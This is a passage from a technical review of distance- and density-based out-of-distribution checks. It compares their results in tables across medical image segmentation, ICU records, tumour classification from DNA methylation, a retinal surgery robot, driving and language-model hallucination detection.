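The distance detected scans of other organs almost perfectly, but it detected scans of other lung diseases less well than confidence did. The distance used the same features as the forest but no labelled examples, so most of the forest's advantage came from those examples. Taking the cubes from around the tumour helped less, since the forest's AUROC for blood clots was still 93.7% with cubes from random positions.

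The forest performed poorly on small outlines. Without information about which disease to expect, it missed 69% of the blood-clot scans with the smallest predicted tumours. Technical changes could also trigger false alarms. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left lung-cancer scans made with one group of image-reconstruction settings out of its training data, the forest wrongly flagged about 43% of those scans as unfamiliar disease.

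The study tests whether a check can distinguish one collection of scans from another. For these diseases, that is closely related to the quality of the outline, because any tumour the model draws in a patient without lung cancer is wrong. But the check isn't designed to find a badly drawn tumour in a patient who has lung cancer.

### Scoring the outline itself

Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) present a check for segmentation failures in *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*. The check needs only the scan and the predicted outline, so a hospital could use it with a commercial model whose internal features are hidden.

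In one study, five nnU-Nets were trained on prostate MRI scans from one site, and their outlines were combined by majority vote. The average Dice score was 0.93 on scans from the same site. On 86 scans from five other sites, the averages ranged from 0.89 to 0.18. A second experiment used hippocampus scans. The training scans came from healthy people, and the test scans included patients with schizophrenia or Alzheimer's disease.

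Joham and colleagues proposed two ways to turn an outline into a feature vector. One uses only measurements of its shape, such as its largest diameter and how spherical it is. They dropped measurements that hardly varied, had too many extreme values or largely duplicated others, which left 6 for the prostate and 11 for the hippocampus.

The other uses DINOv3, a general vision model trained on a very large number of images. They draw the outline onto each slice of the scan as a transparent orange patch and pass the slice through DINOv3, which produces features for each small square of the image. They average these features, weighting each square by the fraction of it that the outline covers. They then average over slices, giving more weight to those where the outline is larger.

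In both cases, the score is a Mahalanobis distance to the training scans, computed with covariance shrinkage. The DINOv3 version also rescales the features. The reference vectors come from experts' outlines of the training scans, so the distance measures how much a new outline differs from correct ones.

They compared these scores with two established methods. The registration method warps each new scan to match every training scan in turn, applies the same warp to the predicted outline, and records that outline's best Dice score against an expert's outline. The ensemble method measures how well the five networks' outlines agree.

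The table gives the excess error in units of 0.01. This is the error of the accepted outlines, averaged over every possible cutoff, minus what a perfect ranking would achieve. A value of 3.0 means that the accepted outlines had an average Dice score 0.03 lower than with a perfect ranking. Joham and colleagues ranked each site's scans separately and averaged the results for the "within sites" values, and ranked all the scans together for the "pooled" values.

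| What the score uses | Prostate, within sites | Prostate, pooled | Hippocampus, within sites | Hippocampus, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 7.3 | 6.6 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Whole image with outline drawn on | 7.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Outlined region | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Outlined region with outline drawn on | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Shape of the outline | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
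| Registration to training scans | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Whole-image features reflected how a site's scans looked but did not distinguish the failures within that site. Drawing the outline onto the image didn't help on its own, because the orange patch it added had little effect on whole-image features. Most of the improvement came from averaging features only over the outlined region. The same pattern held for two vision models trained on medical images, neither of which was consistently better than DINOv3.

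The differences among the best scores are too small to rank them. On the prostate, registration scored 2.2 and the best DINOv3 score was 3.0, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 1.8. The ensemble scored 3.7 on the prostate, but on the hippocampus it had a clear advantage over the shape score and a more marginal one over DINOv3.

The new scores avoid practical drawbacks of registration and ensembles. Registration requires access to the training scans and can fail without warning, and the ensemble method requires the separate outlines from all five networks.

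### Why pooled rankings flatter some scores

The prostate model's average Dice score was 0.18 at one outside site and 0.89 at another. An out-of-distribution score that depended only on the site could rank every scan from the first as riskier than every scan from the second. If scans from both sites were ranked together, it would appear to predict most of the difference in quality, although it used no information about the individual outlines. Within either site, it would rank scans no better than chance.

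The whole-image scores roughly followed this pattern. A simple comparison of whole-image texture and brightness had an excess error of 7.5 within sites but only 5.5 in the pooled ranking.

Pooling also gives large sites more influence. In the hippocampus experiment, one site supplied 270 of the 320 cases, so a score could fail at the other site with little effect on the pooled result.

A pooled ranking is still useful for a group of hospitals that sends its riskiest scans to one team of experts, because it helps the team identify the sites where the model performs badly. But at a hospital where the average Dice score is 0.18, the sensible decision is to stop using the model. Ranking the model's outlines is more useful at a site where some are good and others are bad.

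Scans made in a similar way can also have outlines of different quality, so a score that rates them alike may be wrong. The sites with averages of 0.18 and 0.89 both used a receiver coil inside the rectum, unlike the training site, though their magnets differed in strength.

### What the score has to encode

A whole-image score is the same for a good and a bad outline of the same scan. To detect a bad outline, a score has to encode both the outline and the tissue it covers.

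A whole-image score can predict that a scan will be difficult. In *Context Matters*, Gehad, Zerefa and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict poor outlines from features of whole images, and reached AUROCs of 69% to 80%. But the features did not indicate which structure the model had to outline. Two of the tasks used the same collection of hip X-rays, one for the thigh bone and the other for the pelvis, and an X-ray has the same features in both.

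Shape alone is not enough either, because a prostate-shaped outline in the wrong place would have ordinary measurements. Shape is also less informative for lesions, which have no standard form. Joham and colleagues expect tissue appearance to matter more there, but they tested only two organs and have not yet shown this.

Another approach is to test whether the predicted outline is stable. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) replaces some statistics of a brain scan's features with those of training scans and measures how much the outline changes. With one network, this method matched the AUROC of a three-network ensemble. A stable outline can still be wrong if the network makes the same mistake each time.

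Any score that depends on the predicted outline can fail when the model draws nothing. *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) reports that disagreement among five networks detected poor outlines on external CT and MRI scans with an AUROC of 92% to 94%. That range excludes structures that the networks missed entirely, 75 in one version of the system and 88 in the other, because there was no outline to score.

A simple rule can flag an empty outline when the organ should be in the scan. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan tried the same rule for lung tumours and found that it wrongly flagged only about 3% of familiar scans, but all the patients in those scans had a tumour. Most people in a screening programme have no tumour, so an empty outline is usually correct and the rule would flag almost everyone.

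## Evidence from patient records, robots, vehicles and language models

Hospital records can be arbitrarily far from the training data, whereas images are limited because pixel values have a maximum. A misplaced decimal point or a wrong unit can make one number in a record a thousand times too large, and a model will still produce a prediction.

### Errors in the record

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) trained models to predict from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care whether the patient would die in hospital. They used MIMIC-III, with 21,139 stays at a Boston hospital, and eICU, with 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States. Each record had 588 features: six statistics, such as the mean and maximum, for each of 14 measurements in each of seven time periods.

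To imitate data errors, they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. For most of the networks and ensembles, AUROC fell far below 50% as the error grew, even though larger errors should be easier to detect. Hein and colleagues' argument about inputs that move outward along a ray probably explains this drop, since increasing a single feature also moves a record along a straight line.

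Two simple models of the patient records themselves, an autoencoder and a Gaussian density, did detect large errors. A Bayesian network also detected them, but it was poor at its main task. It ranked patients who died above survivors only 61% to 63% of the time, compared with about 85% for an ordinary network.

Ulmer and colleagues didn't test distances between features. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) compared 24 scores, including these distances, on eICU and MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same Boston hospital. The table gives AUROC for scores used with a residual network trained to predict deaths. The autoencoder works on the records, not the network's features.

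| Unfamiliar records | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| eICU patients, model trained on MIMIC-IV | 19.5% | 93.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| MIMIC-IV patients, model trained on eICU | 63.6% | 91.2% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| eICU, one feature multiplied by 1,000 | 16.8% | 87.9% | 91.3% | 90.0% |
| eICU, one feature multiplied by 10 | 49.4% | 69.5% | 74.4% | 80.5% |
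| MIMIC-IV, patients first admitted to other care units | 65.0% | 57.7% | 74.0% | 79.4% |
| eICU, other ethnic groups | 51.3% | 59.2% | 58.4% | 55.1% |
| MIMIC-IV, younger patients | 53.9% | 54.3% | 55.4% | 56.8% |

The most worrying result for confidence is in the first row. With a plainer network, confidence had an AUROC of only 13.4%. This means that in about 87 of every 100 pairs of patients, one from the familiar collection and one from the unfamiliar, the model was more confident about the unfamiliar one. A transformer raised the AUROC to 66.1%, but in a two-dimensional test its confidence still grew in some directions away from the data.

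The Mahalanobis distance clearly improves detection of large errors and of records from another collection. Records from another collection may be an easy test, since Ulmer and colleagues found that eICU and the older Boston collection hardly overlapped when plotted together.

Corrupted data don't always lie farther away. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) applied several kinds of corruption to recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The Mahalanobis distance detected the corruption better than scores based on the network's predictions when the recordings had a different sampling rate, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode. But it did worse than guessing when a filter had removed the slow waves. One possible reason is that the filter removes variation from the signal and so moves the features towards the class means, much as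 shrinking the feature vectors did in SwinV2-B.

### Patients who look ordinary

Every score in the table is close to guessing for ethnicity and age. The autoencoder does no better than the distances, even though it uses the whole record, so feature collapse probably isn't the main problem. The groups overlap, since a patient aged 69 and one aged 71 can have nearly the same measurements. Missing that difference does no harm if the model is equally accurate for both.

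Ulmer and colleagues held out groups of patients by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and type of admission, and found that only newborns were easy to detect as out-of-distribution. Using the models' uncertainty to detect emergency admissions was barely better than guessing. In this group, the models ranked patients who died as higher risk than survivors only 71% to 74% of the time, so many of their confident predictions would have been poor.

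The models transferred well between MIMIC-III and eICU, even though these two collections were the easiest to tell apart. A check on the raw records would therefore have flagged many patients whom the models could handle and accepted most of the emergency patients whom they handled badly.

In *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction*, Dam, de Bruin and colleagues (2025) studied a tool that three Dutch hospitals were already using to estimate a patient's risk of dying or returning to intensive care within seven days of leaving it. They trained new versions on the records of 44,837 patients and used an autoencoder to score how unusual each patient was.

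All the versions became less accurate on the most unusual 1% of patients. Among less unusual patients, the score tracked accuracy less consistently. At the Amsterdam university hospital, the hospital's own model became less accurate as patients became more unusual, while models trained elsewhere were less accurate to begin with but stayed at about the same level. When Dam and colleagues left out heart-surgery patients, the models performed similarly.

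Predictions for heart-surgery patients also contained an error that no distance check may be able to detect. At the Amsterdam hospital, 2.2% of these patients died or returned within a week, but a model trained at another hospital, OLVG, predicted an average of 8.5%. The model's training data included plenty of heart-surgery patients, of whom 4.3% had died or returned. Dam and colleagues suggest that the hospitals' surgical techniques and discharge procedures differ, and that the Amsterdam patients may resemble a subset of OLVG's. If the same measurements imply a different risk at another hospital, a distance check can't detect the difference because it compares only the measurements.

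### Tumours outside the classifier's list

Some confident errors lie far from the training data. In *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that identify tumours from DNA methylation, a pattern of chemical marks on DNA that differs between tumour types. They trained one network on 65 classes of sarcoma (cancers of bone and soft tissue) and closely related tumours, and another on 91 classes of brain tumour. They then gave each network the other's tumours as OOD samples, leaving out six classes that appeared in both collections.

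Each network reduced 50,000 measurements to 500 features. The best-performing score represented each class by the single direction that best fit its feature vectors, and flagged samples whose features didn't align closely with any of these directions. "Rejected" in the table is the share of familiar samples flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar ones.

| Score | Sarcoma network, AUROC | Rejected | Brain network, AUROC | Rejected |
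| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direction per class | 97.6% | 7% | 95.7% | 13% |
| Nearest neighbours | 97.4% | 8% | 95.1% | 21% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 92.8% | 55% | 95.6% | 19% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 47% | 84.3% | 61% |

The definition of "rejected" follows from the numbers, which match counts of familiar samples. For the plain Mahalanobis distance, for example, the count is 61 of the 129 held-out sarcomas. The paper's text and tables disagree in places. The tables are probably right, because the text gives that distance an AUROC of 61% on the sarcoma task, which is hard to reconcile with its other results.

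The weak Mahalanobis results are to be expected, because the sarcoma network had 832 training samples for 500 features, too few to estimate a covariance matrix reliably. A method that needs only one direction per class has far fewer values to estimate.

The most informative test used 33 samples from clinical practice, all from tumour types outside the training data. The hospital's working classifier had misclassified all of them, 14 with confidence above 0.9. Alom and colleagues scored the samples using the new sarcoma network and the direction method. From the spread of scores they report, at least 11 of the 14 must have scored above 0.73, while about 97% of the sarcoma training samples scored below 0.67. Most of these confident errors were therefore easy to distinguish from familiar tumours.

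The false alarms would still take up a pathologist's time. A threshold that caught 95% of the clinical samples rejected about 6.5% of familiar ones. If one tumour in 100 were outside the known classes, 1,000 samples would produce about 64 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct alarms. That may be acceptable when the alternative is the wrong cancer treatment, but we can't tell from the 33 samples how often such tumours arrive.

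### A robot that measures its distance to the retina

In the examples so far, a person can review a flagged case before anyone acts on it, but a surgical robot has much less time. *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2023) concerns a robot that holds an injection needle near the retina. An optical probe in the needle takes about 700 depth readings a second, and a network uses them to estimate the distance to the retina's surface. A wrong estimate could cause the robot to push the needle into the tissue.

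The check takes ten readings at a time, arranged as a small image. It gets its features from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs rather than from the distance network. One Gaussian is fitted to the features at each of nine depths, and an image's score is the sum of its nine unsquared Mahalanobis distances. Fitting the Gaussians took only 334 good scans.

Jungo and colleagues tested the check on recordings from pigs' eyes outside the body, using three eyes for training and a fourth for testing. In the first test, they corrupted a growing share of 2,000 scans with noise, blurring, stripes, shifts and other changes, and measured the average error of the distance estimates that the check did not reject.

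With the Mahalanobis check, the error stayed almost constant even when 90% of the scans were corrupted. The distance network's own uncertainty, a normalizing flow and a simple measure of signal quality all did worse than no check. They rejected many good scans and let corrupted ones through. A Mahalanobis distance on the raw readings failed in the same way, so the check needed the pretrained features.

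A classifier trained on examples of corruption matched the Mahalanobis check in this test, but it had seen four of the eight kinds of corruption in training. It did worse on the other four and in the second test, which used 258 good scans and 258 bad ones that had occurred naturally in the recordings. The Mahalanobis check was again the best method, although it missed some bad scans with retina-like structures and rejected some good ones with an unusually bright layer.

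The first test made rejection easier than it would be in surgery. If 30% of the scans were corrupted, each method rejected the 30% with the highest scores. Nobody would know that share during an operation, so the system would need a fixed threshold. At 70 groups of readings a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would interrupt the distance estimate three or four times a second. The robot could probably bridge these short gaps with earlier estimates, and Jungo and colleagues suggest adding a filter that uses past readings. They didn't test how the robot or a surgeon would respond to a rejected scan.

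### What a driving test has to measure

A vehicle's cameras also produce a steady stream of inputs, but the scene is far less controlled. An advertisement beside the road and an object in the lane can both be unfamiliar, but only the object calls for braking. AUROC on a set of images does not distinguish between them, so a safety test has to count missed hazards and needless braking.

The choice of features affects which hazards a monitor can detect. Features averaged over the whole camera image may hardly change when a small object appears on the road. Scoring each detected object separately avoids this problem but can't flag a pedestrian the detector missed, just as scoring outlines can't flag a tumour the model never outlined.

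Delay also matters more in a car than in a hospital archive. A monitor that checks ten frames a second and waits for three suspicious frames in a row reacts 0.2 seconds later than one that acts on the first. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 2.8 metres in that time. Researchers can measure this delay on recorded video, but they need a simulation or road trial in which the alarm slows the car to find out whether the monitor prevents more collisions than it causes.

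### Unfamiliar text and false answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token, and the final layer turns the last token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Engineers can measure distances between hidden states as they do between a classifier's features. Choosing the reference data is harder, because the training text is enormous and often secret.

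Ren and colleagues introduced the relative Mahalanobis distance and later adapted it to models that summarise and translate text. The usual version averages the hidden states over a text. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) describes the adapted score, which subtracts the distance to a large, general collection of text instead of the distance to all the training data, as in the original.

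That can reveal an unfamiliar kind of document, but a model can write a false sentence about a familiar subject. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues tested whether such distances identify bad answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. They measured how much answer quality improves when a system rejects the answers with the highest uncertainty scores. On their scale, random rejection gets 0 and rejecting the worst answers first gets 1.

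Distances based on the average hidden state of an answer scored around zero or below on most datasets. They were useful only on a set of school mathematics problems, where the probability the model assigned to its answer still worked better.

Vazhentsev and colleagues got better results with three changes to the method. They measured a distance for each token before averaging, fitted the Gaussian only to answers known to be good, and trained a linear regression to predict answer quality from the distances at all layers. The table gives the results for Llama. "Both" adds the answer's probability to the regression, and the last column shows the same method trained only on other datasets.

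| Questions | Answer's probability | Distances | Both | Both, trained on other datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple choice, many subjects (MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Medical questions (MedQUAD) | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

The distances clearly contain information about errors, and the full method added only 5% to 8% to the running time, whereas methods that sample several answers added at least 315%. But the regression was fitted to labelled answers and can give a layer's distance a positive or negative weight, so its success doesn't imply that false answers are generally far from good ones.

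The last two columns show how much the method depends on those labels. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the score fell from 0.35 to 0.12 when the training data came from other datasets. A different way of combining distance and probability scored higher in that test, at 0.28, but this was hardly better than probability alone. A common misconception is likely to appear often in a model's training text, so there is little reason to expect it to look unfamiliar.

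Vazhentsev and colleagues also tried to find false claims within longer answers. The trained distance score had an AUROC of 65%, against 62% for the probability of the claim. A method that checks whether the model's alternative wordings would change the claim's meaning reached 72%, and combining it with the distances raised this to 75%.

### Do confident falsehoods lie far away?

Some newer methods appear to separate false answers from true ones by density, but they create that separation through training. *Hallucination as an Anomaly* (2026) fits a density to compressed hidden states and flags an answer when the density drops. The method trains on pairs of true and false answers, and part of the objective pushes the false ones into low-density regions. A false answer unlike those in the training pairs may well stay in a dense region.

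*Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG* (2025) measures a different distance, between the hidden states of the answer and those of the prompt, which contains retrieved documents. This addresses the narrower question of whether the answer fits its sources. The method works on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that gather information from other tokens, because features of a whole layer gave a less clear signal.

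Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, adapted two OOD scores to measure how decisively a language model chooses each token. One score measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the chosen token's weights, and the other measures how far the hidden state is from the boundary where the model would choose another token. On commonsense questions answered by a small Llama model, the boundary score detected wrong answers with an AUROC of up to 69.2%, compared with 63.2% for a standard score based on token probabilities.

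The alignment score needs an estimate of the average training feature. Liu and colleagues got a lower AUROC when they computed this estimate from the questions' training set (62.8%) than when they used the origin of the latent space instead (66.1%). Both scores are closer to a measure of confidence than to a distance from familiar data, so a model that is confidently wrong can pass them.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compared 46 uncertainty scores, including Mahalanobis distances, on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The tests covered answers unsupported by a supplied document, wrong short answers, unsupported claims in long answers, and questions about things that don't exist. The scores were often only weakly related to these failures, and their ranking changed substantially from one test to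 another.

On this evidence, confident falsehoods aren't reliably far from the reference data. The models tested were small by current standards, and larger ones may represent truth and falsehood differently. But a false answer on a familiar subject can use the same words and sentence patterns as a true one, whatever the model's size.

### How close the tests came to real use

| Setting | What distance or density caught | What it missed | Test data |
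| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care | Large data errors, another collection | Most differences between patient groups | Past records |
| Tumour DNA | Tumours outside the known classes | Some unfamiliar tumours, at the cost of false alarms | Public collections, 33 clinical samples |
| Eye surgery | Most corrupted scans | Bad scans that resembled a retina | Recordings from pigs' eyes |
| Language models | Some errors like those in labelled examples | Many errors on new kinds of question | Benchmark questions |

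The tumour samples provide the only confirmed errors here from a working system, but Alom and colleagues selected them because the classifier had failed on them. The Dutch intensive-care tool was already in use, but the researchers calculated its unfamiliarity scores later from past records. None of these studies measured whether a warning changed what a doctor, surgeon or user did next.
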